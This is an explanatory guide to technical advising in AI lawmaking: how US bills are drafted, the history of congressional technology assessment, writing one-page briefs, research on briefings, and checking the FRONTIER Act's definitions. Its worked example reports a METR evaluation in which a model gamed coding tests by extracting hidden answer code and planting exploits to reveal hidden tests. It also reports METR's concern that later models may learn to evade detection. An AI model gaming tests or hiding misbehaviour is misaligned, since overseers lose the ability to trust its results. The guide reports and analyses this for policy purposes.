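# Technical Advisers in AI Lawmaking: Writing Briefs, Checking Bills and Drafting Legal Text

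## How a bill is written and who supplies the technical advice

A technical adviser in AI lawmaking gives legislators and their staff the technical facts they need to write, check or amend a bill. Some of these advisers trained in AI safety research, the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. Advisers explain research findings, test a bill's definitions and numbers against real systems, and help lawyers turn a safety requirement into a duty that a company can follow and a court can enforce. They work in legislatures, government agencies, think tanks, nonprofits, universities and AI companies.

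Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, an article on expertise in the US legislature, reports that legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by June. In Washington, the starting point is often vague. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction.

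### The technical terms

A *model*, the core of an AI product, is a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) and the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A *system* is a model plus everything a company builds around it, such as the user interface, standing instructions, content filters, and tools for searching the web or running code. One model can be used in thousands of systems sold by other firms, so a duty on the model's maker and a duty on the system's seller may fall on different companies.

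Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters so that it does better on example data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Recent US bills generally reserve the term "frontier model" for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). For a standard language model, a common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is part of the appeal of compute as a legal test.

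*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller body of data, to specialise it or change its behaviour. It usually takes a small fraction of the compute used for the original training. Anyone with access to the weights can do it, and can use it to remove safeguards.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model or system can do or how it tends to behave. The result depends on the set-up. A model that fails a task when given only a simple prompt may pass with better tools and more time, so a failure is weaker evidence of what the model can do than a success.

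### From an idea to a rule

Anyone may draft a federal bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce one. *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, a Congressional Research Service guide, lists party leaders, staff, federal agencies, states, journalists and interest groups among the sources of ideas. A member's office with an idea has to work out what problem it wants to solve, which committee would receive the bill, who might cosponsor it and what it would cost.

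An adviser has the most freedom at this point, including the freedom to argue against having a bill. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) warns that legislation is sometimes the wrong tool. Existing law may already do the job, an agency may only need to be persuaded to enforce that law differently, or nobody may be able to state the policy specifically enough. An office has this last problem if it wants to require that a model be "safe" but has no test of safety in mind.

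Staff next take the policy to legislative counsel, the legislature's own lawyers. House offices do not have to use them, but nearly all do, and a bill may go through several drafts. Counsel's guide lists what a draft must settle:

- to whom the policy applies, and with what exceptions
- who administers it
- what happens to those who do not comply
- when it takes effect, and how much lead time agencies and companies need
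- how it fits with existing law

In an AI bill, several of these questions are technical. One question of scope is whether a duty should reach a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, and a lawyer cannot word the answer well without knowing what fine-tuning can change. Lead time depends on how long a developer needs to build and run a new evaluation. An outside adviser normally gives these answers to the member's staff, because the House Office of the Legislative Counsel works in confidence for members and committees and does not serve the public directly.

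Some sponsors then publish a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment before formal introduction. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, did this in June 2026 with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the 269-page draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also preempt, or override, state laws on AI model development for three years. A discussion draft gives many outside advisers their first chance to read the bill's wording, while the sponsors can still change it without a vote.

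Once a bill is introduced, its sponsor can no longer change the text freely. A House sponsor introduces a bill by signing it and dropping it in the hopper, a box at the clerk's desk, with a statement of Congress's constitutional authority to pass it. The bill receives a number and goes to committee, normally on the same day. From then on the text belongs to the House, and the sponsor can correct even a cosmetic error only by amendment. If the text says 10^25 where the sponsor meant 10^26, the threshold stays ten times too low until the bill is amended.

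The Speaker assigns a bill to a committee by subject, on the advice of the Parliamentarian, the House's authority on procedure, so a bill's wording affects where it goes. According to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI policy in the US government*, the House science committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, while Energy and Commerce covers commercial AI regulation and consumer protection. A bill that gives NIST the main role may therefore go to different members than a bill about companies' duties to customers. Offices can consult the Parliamentarian in advance, so an adviser who raises the point early gives the sponsor a choice.

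Most measures go no further than committee. In the Congress of 2017 and 2018, House members introduced 8,840 bills and resolutions and the House passed 1,321, about 15 percent, by the Congressional Research Service's count. For a bill that does move, the first step is usually a public hearing with witnesses of differing views, according to *The Legislative Process*, the House's own account. The committee then holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on it. An adviser can testify, suggest questions for staff to put to other witnesses, and give a committee member the text of an amendment. General comments are of little use at this stage because members need to know which words to strike and insert. Advisers have a smaller opportunity to contribute through the committee's written report on the bill, which agencies and courts sometimes consult to learn what Congress meant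 by a term.

On the floor, members can change a bill only through individual amendments, and sometimes they can't offer any. The House often passes broadly supported measures under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate and amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Both chambers must pass identical text before the bill goes to the President. An adviser can still help here by checking the wording. If the House version regulates "models" and the Senate version regulates "systems", the staff negotiating the final text need to know which companies each word would cover.

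A statute often leaves details to an agency, which fills them in through rulemaking. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with its reasons. Advisers can influence test methods, reporting forms and, where the statute allows, later changes to a threshold, but they cannot widen the law beyond what Congress wrote. 80,000 Hours considers implementation a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, which is a reason for advisers to keep working on a law after it is signed.

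Most US states follow a similar order but move faster, and the governor takes the President's place. Colorado is typical in relying on a central drafting office. Meyer explains in *How a Bill Becomes a…Bill!* that the sponsor files a request, which the office passes to one of three subject teams. The process differs more abroad, where the executive usually originates legislation. In the EU, the European Commission writes the proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council of national governments each amend it before negotiating a common text. Advisers can contribute early through the Commission's consultation and impact assessment. In the UK, government departments instruct the government's own drafting lawyers on most bills that become law, so much of the technical work happens in the civil service before a bill reaches Parliament. Members of Parliament first vote on the principle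 of the bill, and a committee then examines its wording.

### The people who advise

Staff in members' personal offices each cover several policy areas, and AI may be only one of them. Committee staff specialise and take a larger part in writing legislation. Both kinds of job are almost always partisan, so an adviser can lose contacts when control of a chamber changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so committee chairs will change party in January 2027, and many of the staff who write bills will change with them. Legislative counsel are nonpartisan and stay, but their expertise is in law and drafting.

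Fellows bring technical knowledge into these offices for a limited time. The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress, for example, place technologists with members or agencies. Congress can get permanent expertise from its own research agencies, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs. Specialists in executive agencies know what an agency could carry out. The main group of these specialists for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within NIST. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package Congress was advancing that month allowed the center up to $10 million.

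Outside government, think-tank analysts publish research and brief staff, and nonprofit policy advisers comment on drafts, often for organisations that want a particular result. Company policy teams know best how developers train and test their models, but their employers have money at stake in the rules. Hammond makes this point about the chip company Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a financial interest in the rules on chip sales. Congress needs this expertise, but it also needs someone who can tell when a technical claim serves a company's commercial interests, and few offices employ anyone who can.

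### The Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

For two decades Congress had its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created by an act of 1972. Senator Edward Bartlett had voiced its founders' complaint in 1963, when he objected that committees relied for expert advice on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a committee chair, the office's board or its director could start a study. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the director was a non-voting member. Staff and outside contractors gathered the evidence, and the reports analysed the issue without recommending a policy. OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers.

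In 1980, for example, Congress was considering whether to make explosives manufacturers add taggants, chemical markers that might let police trace a bomb's materials. Manufacturers said the markers would be costly and would not work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that taggants could help investigators but had real safety and cost problems, and it laid out the options with their trade-offs. Congress declined to impose the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* points out that lawmakers had not had to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

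Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when the agency's budget was about $22 million a year. Critics said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work, and some Republicans thought it was biased, especially in its sceptical work on President Reagan's missile-defence plan. Supporters and opponents also complained that OTA was slow, which is the criticism that matters most for bill-writing. Some studies took 18 months or more and arrived after Congress had decided.

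GAO has since taken over part of the job. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. The team gave Congress over 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Orice Williams Brown, 2026) reports more than 640 instances of technical assistance to members across the whole agency in fiscal 2025, a category that includes comments on bills. That total covers every subject GAO handles, and about a third of the instances concerned appropriations law. The agency is also shrinking. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported that House appropriators proposed taking most of their cuts to the legislative branch from GAO and the Library of Congress, the parent of the Congressional Research Service. GAO's appropriation held level in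 2026, but rising costs mean that its 2027 request would pay for about 10 percent fewer staff than it had in late 2024.

Whether Congress should rebuild OTA depends partly on how well the GAO team replaces it. Tim Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, argued that Congress already had more technical capacity than critics allowed. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the GAO team is "better than nothing" but no full substitute. A 2019 review commissioned by Congress took a middle position, recommending that Congress strengthen the existing agencies and add a small advisory office. Representative Mark Takano (2024), a California Democrat, told House appropriators that Congress had acted only on the first recommendation. The R Street Institute's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists other objections to reviving OTA, including the cost, the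 addition of another expert bureaucracy, and the fear that its reports would become a basis for more government intervention.

The duplication argument is stronger than it was in 1995 because GAO now has a team with this mission. But a new design could fix the old office's worst fault, its slowness, and Takano's latest bill tries to do this. He introduced H.R. 10946 on October 29, 2026 with three fellow Democrats and Obernolte. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* explains that any member or committee could ask the revived office for help with proposed legislation without the board's approval, and the office would have to respond within 14 days. Full assessments would still go through the board, which would have to balance requests from the two parties as far as practicable.

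An answer within two weeks could reach a staff member while a draft can still be changed. Producing it would require staff, and the bill specifies no funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* gives $6 million as the most recent request. OTA's last budget would be worth about $45 million today, and Zach Graves, who made the case for a revival in 2018, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

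## Writing a technical brief for a legislator's office

A technical brief gives a lawmaker or staff member the technical facts for one decision, such as whether to cosponsor a bill, which of two definitions to send to legislative counsel, or how to vote on an amendment at markup. Most briefs should fit on one or two pages, because the staff member who reads them also covers several other policy areas.

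### From the request to the finished page

Staff often ask for "something on" a topic, and an adviser who takes the request literally will write a background paper that nobody uses. It is better to ask first what the member has to decide and by when, which choices are still open, and who else will read the answer. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes this approach. A go-between working on a US child-protection law began by meeting the staff of the committees that were due to amend it, to assess what they needed. The date of the decision determines how long the brief should be. If markup is on Thursday, half a page on Tuesday is more useful than ten pages on Friday. If the office has no decision to make, a conversation will probably help more than a brief.

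The answer goes at the top of the brief. Researchers tend to write briefs like research papers, with the conclusion after the methods and results. But most state policymakers say they are more likely to skim a report than read it in full, according to earlier work cited in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023). The paper recommends one or two pages in plain language, with a single main point that the reader sees immediately. One way to test a draft is to cover everything after the second sentence and ask whether the staff member could still act sensibly.

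The brief then gives the two or three facts that the answer depends on, meaning those that would change the answer if they were false. Other facts can go in an attachment. Each fact needs a source and a date, since the aide may have to defend it to another office an hour later.

The adviser then states how confident they are, and why. Readers do not reliably work this out from statistics. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues gave Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early-childhood programs. The officials gave larger studies more weight, but much less than their size justified. One US study had about 38 times the sample of another, but the economists roughly calculated that the officials gave it only about five times the weight. An aide is therefore likely to get more from "this is one small study and nobody has repeated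 it" than from a sample size in brackets.

A brief should also set out the options, including leaving the text alone, and the drawbacks of each. Drawbacks include expense, drafting time, and the cases an option would miss. The Office of Technology Assessment did this for explosives taggants, without choosing among the options. An adviser who favours one option should say so in a sentence marked as a recommendation, so that the reader can separate it from the facts. Even an open recommendation may reduce trust in the adviser. A co-developer of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a US program that matches researchers with legislators, argued in Undark (2024) that academic researchers are most credible when they are not pressing a political agenda. A recommendation on a specific bill may also count as lobbying.

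The brief ends with what would change the answer, such as a new test result or a different wording of the amendment. Offices reuse old briefs, and a claim about AI models can be out of date within months.

Two people should check the draft. A specialist looks for errors in the numbers and for claims that go beyond their source. A non-specialist reads the page once, puts it down, and explains the answer and the reason for it in their own words. If the explanation is wrong, the adviser needs to rewrite the page, even if every sentence on it is correct.

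### A worked example

In June 2026 the nonprofit testing group METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that is easy to summarise badly. METR wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To do this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take a person anywhere from a few minutes to a day. A horizon of ten hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

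The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as set. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

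| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies well beyond the test's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is almost 900 times its bottom because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave one estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, a ratio of less than five. METR does not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It judged instead from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research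 tasks.

Now suppose that a House committee will mark up an AI bill on Thursday, July 16, 2026. One amendment, invented for this example, would require an outside audit of any model with a METR time horizon above 20 hours. An aide to a committee member asks an adviser for a paragraph on the METR result. A poor reply might read:

> METR, a leading independent evaluator, has found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can work on its own for up to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, though other estimates put the figure at 11.3 or 71 hours. The model also cheated at a record rate. These findings show how fast humans are losing control of AI and why mandatory audits are urgently needed. Some methodological questions remain.

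A usable reply takes a page:

> **For markup on Thursday, July 16**
>
> **Question.** Can the amendment use a METR time horizon of 20 hours to decide which models need an outside audit?
>
> **Answer.** It can't as drafted, because it has no rule for counting attempts in which the model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores below 20 hours or far above it, depending on how the tester counts them.
>
> **Basis.**
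>
> - The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how long a model can run unattended.
> - METR's standard method counts cheating as failure and gives about 11 hours, with a likely range of 5 to 40. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. METR does not call any of these figures robust. (METR report, June 26, 2026. OpenAI reviewed it before publication.)
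> - METR believes, on other evidence, that the model is not far ahead of the best existing ones.
>
> **Confidence.** I have high confidence that this test cannot place the model above or below 20 hours, because METR built the test and does not trust the result. I have low confidence in any estimate of the true figure.
>
> **Options.**
>
> 1. Keeping the 20-hour line and writing METR's standard method into the text would be quick to draft, but the likely range would still run from well below the line to well above it.
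> 2. Using training compute instead would let developers calculate the figure in advance, but it measures the size of the training run and is only a rough guide to ability.
> 3. Replacing the line with a requirement to publish test results, scoring rules and ranges would avoid relying on one number, but it would not trigger an audit.
>
> **What would change this answer.** The answer would change if a version of the test with longer tasks and fewer openings for cheating gave similar results under different scoring methods.
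>
> **Interest.** My organisation supports mandatory audits. This brief takes no position on the amendment.

The biggest change is that the second version answers a question about the amendment. The first leaves out the 20-hour line, so the aide would have to work out what the result means for Thursday's vote. The aide would probably get it wrong, because the first version opens with the largest figure, which suggests that the model is far over the line.

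The claim that the model "can work on its own for up to 270 hours" contains two errors. It confuses the time horizon with running time, and it presents 270 hours as an achievement, although METR gets that figure only by counting cheating as success. METR scored one set of results in three ways, but the phrase "other estimates" suggests that three groups measured the model and disagreed. A reader who believes that may well settle on the middle estimate, which has the widest interval.

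This is also why the usable version leaves out the 71-hour figure. An aide can't act on an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the other two figures already show that the scoring method decides the result. The adviser should still have the 71-hour figure ready in case someone asks. The brief rounds 11.3 to "about 11" because the decimal suggests more precision than a range of 5 to 40 hours supports.

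The poor version also includes a recommendation. "Urgent need for mandatory audits" reads like a finding, but the test did not examine whether audits work. "Slipping out of human control" does not match METR's own reading either. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to evade detection. That argument matters for AI policy, but Thursday's vote does not depend on it, so the usable version leaves it out and discloses the adviser's interest instead.

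The adviser also cuts "leading independent evaluator," because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. One short sentence about OpenAI's review is enough for the aide to answer a colleague who raises it.

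Careful researchers are more likely to fail in the opposite direction:

> The standard method gives a time-horizon estimate of 11.3 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Such estimates are sensitive to which tasks are chosen, how the model is prompted and how cheating attempts are treated. The rate of detected cheating may also depend on how the task instructions are worded.

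All of this is accurate, but the aide still cannot tell whether the amendment would work. "Some methodological questions remain" has the same fault, because the reader cannot tell whether the questions matter. A caveat belongs in a brief if it could change the decision, and it should go next to the claim it limits. Here, the caveat about the treatment of cheating answers the aide's question.

### Choosing between a page, a memo, a conversation and a list of questions

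| Form | When it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-page brief | The office has one decision to make by a known date, and the reader must pass the facts on | It has no room for a second question |
| Longer memo, perhaps five to ten pages | The office is drafting a bill and faces several linked choices | Many readers stop after the first page |
| Oral briefing | Staff do not yet know what to ask, or want to test their understanding | It leaves no record to check |
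| Hearing questions | A witness has facts that the office lacks | A member has only a few minutes, and a witness can evade |

A memo should open with the one-page brief and then give the details, which here include the 71-hour figure, the examples of cheating and the terms on which OpenAI gave METR access.

Survey results differ on how much officials value written briefs. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012), in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, describe one survey in which 79 percent of respondents called them valuable, though critics objected that some questions were leading. In another, covering Africa, Latin America and Asia, people working in policy ranked briefs among the least useful sources and preferred in-person events and advice from individual experts. Conversation is especially useful on technical subjects because the adviser can hear a misunderstanding and correct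 it. *Evaluating and Using Observational Evidence* found that policymakers had no standard way of judging the quality of evidence, and recommended inviting scientists into departments for an informal "scientific chat" about planned policies. On Think Tanks' *Should think tanks write policy briefs?* suggests handing over a brief to help an official recall parts of a discussion.

Hearing questions need the most preparation per line. Under each one the adviser should note why it matters, what is already public, and what to ask if the witness avoids it. For a witness from OpenAI, the METR report suggests these:

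- When your model cheats on a test of its abilities, do you count that as a pass or a failure in the results you publish?
- METR says your company had to approve its report. Would you let an evaluator publish its conclusions about risk without your approval?
- METR says an outside tester needs deep access to your internal systems to check whether newer models are just getting better at hiding misbehaviour. Will you give that access, and to whom?

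All three questions ask for something the witness can supply and the office cannot look up. The member can also read them aloud without explaining what a time horizon is.

### Field experiments on briefs and briefings

Several research teams have run randomised trials to test whether information from research changes what officials believe or do. The trials covered child welfare, taxes, nutrition, veterans' affairs and Covid-19, so applying the results to AI law takes some guesswork.

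A document alone seems to have little effect. Beynon and colleagues emailed more than 75,000 people on the contact lists of development-research organisations, and 807 signed up. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 200. One group got a three-page brief on whether farming programs improve children's nutrition. Two others got the same brief with an opinion piece, credited either to a named expert or to an unnamed research fellow. The fourth got a brief on another subject. Readers who already held strong views barely changed them, while some who had no opinion formed one that matched the evidence. The opinion piece influenced what readers did afterwards more than what they believed.

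These results are weak evidence about legislators. The participants were volunteers, most worked for aid organisations or charities, and half had dropped out by the first follow-up survey. They also reported their own actions, which the researchers mostly could not verify. The evidence on nutrition was inconclusive, so the brief gave readers little to act on. A brief that clearly answers a question the reader has asked might do better, but this trial did not test one.

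Scott and colleagues tested a more persistent approach in 2020 and 2021. They sent 3,034 US state legislators on health committees, and their staff, up to 75 emails with short research summaries, while 1,016 other legislators got none. The first group published 24 percent more social media posts that used research language about Covid-19. Posts are weak evidence of how legislators will vote, and the increase was uneven, with 31 percent fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. Each mailing led on average to about two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or a request to testify. That is very few for thousands of recipients, but two such exchanges may be worth an adviser's effort.

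In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a program centered on personal contact, in the US Congress. The trial covered 96 congressional offices and, separately, 226 researchers. Trained staff asked each office in the program what it was working on in child and family policy, then matched it with researchers and set up meetings. The researchers could supply fact sheets, testify or review bill language, but the program did no lobbying. The control offices got publicly available research materials.

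Crowley and colleagues then read the bills that the offices introduced over six months. They found that 23.3 percent more offices in the program group than in the control group introduced child and family bills containing research language. Staff in the program group also rated research 7 percent higher as a way of understanding issues, but they did not value it more for directly shaping policy, the use an adviser on bill text most wants to encourage.

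The outcome measure is loose because a bill could qualify by citing findings or by calling for a study, and neither shows that its authors understood the evidence or that the evidence improved the bill. Some of the program's developers also designed the trial, and six months is too short to see which bills became law. The team reports repeating the approach with about 20 state legislators in Texas, which shows that others can run it, but the number is too small to confirm the effect. A specialist's check is meant to catch errors like the one in Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), by one of the trial's designers. The article reports that legislators introduced 23 percent more *bills* that refer to research, but the manuscript counts *offices*.

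The best evidence of a change in policy comes from Brazil. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample at a national convention to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. Those who attended also took home a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. About 32 percent of the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points, but with a standard error of 5.3 points, the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 20. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the gain across everyone invited was about four points.

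The economists picked a favourable case, since reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and a mayor can adopt them without a vote. An AI audit requirement has none of these advantages. The experiment also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well.

Briefings on pending bills come closest to a technical adviser's work. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which members of a state legislature received research on particular proposals. The research raised cosponsorship by 60 percent over its usual rate, though the effect was small in absolute terms. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer put it at about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. When the research criticised one bill, cosponsorship and votes in favour of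 it fell, so legislators were not simply responding to the attention a bill received.

He returned to the same legislature in 2016 to repeat the experiment and see whether the information spread. LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019) reports that for every ten legislators whom a research report persuaded to support a bill, about eight colleagues in the same office suites followed. An adviser with time for only a few meetings may therefore reach more members than those they meet.

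Who delivers the information appears to matter a great deal. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, and finds no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. A nonpartisan legislative staffer had more influence than the professional lobbyists or a passionate public advocate. An adviser whose organisation campaigns on AI therefore has reason to share facts with the legislature's own research staff as well as with members. Members may welcome this. In interviews for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, participants unanimously chose independent research agencies as the most effective and feasible way to get more evidence into health policy. One participant wished that academics would get in touch more often, so that evidence rather than lobbyists would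 drive bill ideas.

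## Checking a bill's definitions

A bill's definitions determine which companies and systems its duties apply to. If a law requires an audit of every "frontier model", a company whose product falls outside that definition can ignore the requirement. Drafters seldom write these definitions from scratch. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces almost every legal definition of AI now in use to one of four earlier texts. It finds that drafters often copy a definition whole, or combine pieces of several, without seeing the assumptions behind the originals.

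The handbook also argues that careless definitions now do more harm. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still let an agency define a term, but the statute has to grant that power expressly and identify the right term. The handbook therefore goes too far when it concludes that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. Even with an express grant, the agency may be slow to define the term. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there is still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

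### A test in five steps

An adviser can check any bill's definitions in the same way:

1. **Trace every defined term.** Search for each place where the bill uses the term, and read the sentence with the definition in the term's place. Note any sentence that stops making sense, and any important word that has no definition.
2. **Open every cross-reference.** Read the provision it points to, in the current version, and confirm that it contains what the bill needs.
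3. **List real systems and companies.** Ask the member's staff which of them the law should cover, which it should leave alone, and which they have not thought about.
4. **Run each one through the words.** Take one element of the definition at a time and write down yes, no or unclear. The results show over-inclusion (the rule catches cases its authors did not intend) and under-inclusion (it misses cases they did intend).
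5. **Look for cheap ways out.** Ask what a company could rename, reorganise or postpone to escape the definition without making its system any safer.

It helps to list the systems before studying the definition closely, because people who have just read a definition tend to think of examples that fit it. Tracing terms and looking up references takes patience and a search function, but choosing the systems and testing them against the definition takes technical knowledge.

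The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a good bill to practise on because it can be compared with an earlier version. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsors developed it as part of the same framework as their June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The July bill has three tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model it deploys and must report serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones must hire a licensed outside body, an independent verification organization, to review their safety arrangements continuously.

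The sponsors' copy is dated July 22. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page records that the House received the bill the next day, as H.R. 9925, and links to the official print. An adviser who finds a flaw in the sponsors' copy should check the official print before reporting it.

### Cross-references that lead nowhere

Section 2 of the FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions (1) to (22), but other provisions refer to them by letter. For example, a frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model with the computing power set out in "subsection (l)", which does not exist in section 2. The twelfth letter of the alphabet is l, and paragraph (12) defines "frontier model" and contains the compute figure. Matching letters to numbers in this way also gives sensible results for k, o, p, t and v. The definitions probably had letters in an earlier version, and somebody renumbered them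 without updating the references.

This mistake is clerical, and courts do correct obvious slips. The reference is also unnecessary in the definition of a frontier developer, because a frontier model must exceed the compute figure anyway. The sponsors should still fix it, because the same wrong letters appear in section 3, where Congress would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce the power to raise the thresholds and to decide what counts as a major change to a model. A company fighting one of those rules could argue that Congress never identified which number the official may raise or which term the official may interpret. The argument would probably fail, but the company could use it to delay the rule.

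The compute figure looks wrong in the formatted copy, which prints it as "10✖26". Taken literally, that is 260 operations, which every AI model ever trained would exceed. The plain-text version in the same file gives 10^26, as does the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is most likely a typesetting error, and it may not appear in the official print.

Two other references in the FRONTIER Act are harder to spot because the provisions they cite exist. Before raising a threshold, the Under Secretary must consider the effect on companies subject to "sections 5 and 6". Section 6 only says that developers in each higher tier also owe the duties of the tiers below. The transparency duties are in section 4, so the sponsors probably meant sections 4 and 5. As the text stands, the Under Secretary need not consider developers below the large tier, whose routine duties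 are all in section 4.

The other is in the list of violations that can cost a very large developer up to $1 million a day. The list includes subsection (k) of section 5, which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and requires nothing of developers. It omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep their assessment records for five years, and subsection (n), which requires them to show officials the unredacted versions. The Attorney General could seek a court order against a developer that destroyed its records, but the list provides no fine for destroying them.

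Leftover words can cause similar trouble. A California committee analysis found a leftover "in 2024" in SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that the state's governor vetoed that year. A stray year can do more harm than a stray letter because the sentence may still make sense with it. If the year follows a phrase about training a model, for instance, a reader could conclude that the rule covers only models trained in that year. An adviser can search a bill for every date and check what each one is for in a few minutes.

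### What counts as a model

The FRONTIER Act gives "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the meanings they have in section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter defines only one of these terms, "artificial intelligence". An adviser who searches the same pages for "AI model" will find a definition, but it belongs to a 2023 executive order that the editors reprint as a note. It applied only to that order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Unless Congress has amended section 9401 since the 2024 edition, two of the bill's three terms have no definition.

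The June draft did not have this gap. It defined "artificial intelligence model" itself and would have amended section 9401 to cover the abbreviation "AI". The July bill contains neither provision. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes another approach, as Counsel Stack's copy of its definitions shows.

| Text | Meaning of "artificial intelligence model" |
|---|---|
| June discussion draft | The trained parameters that turn an input into an output |
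| California's SB 53 | A machine-based system that works out from its input how to generate outputs |
| FRONTIER Act, July 22 | Whatever section 9401 provides, which is nothing in the 2024 edition |

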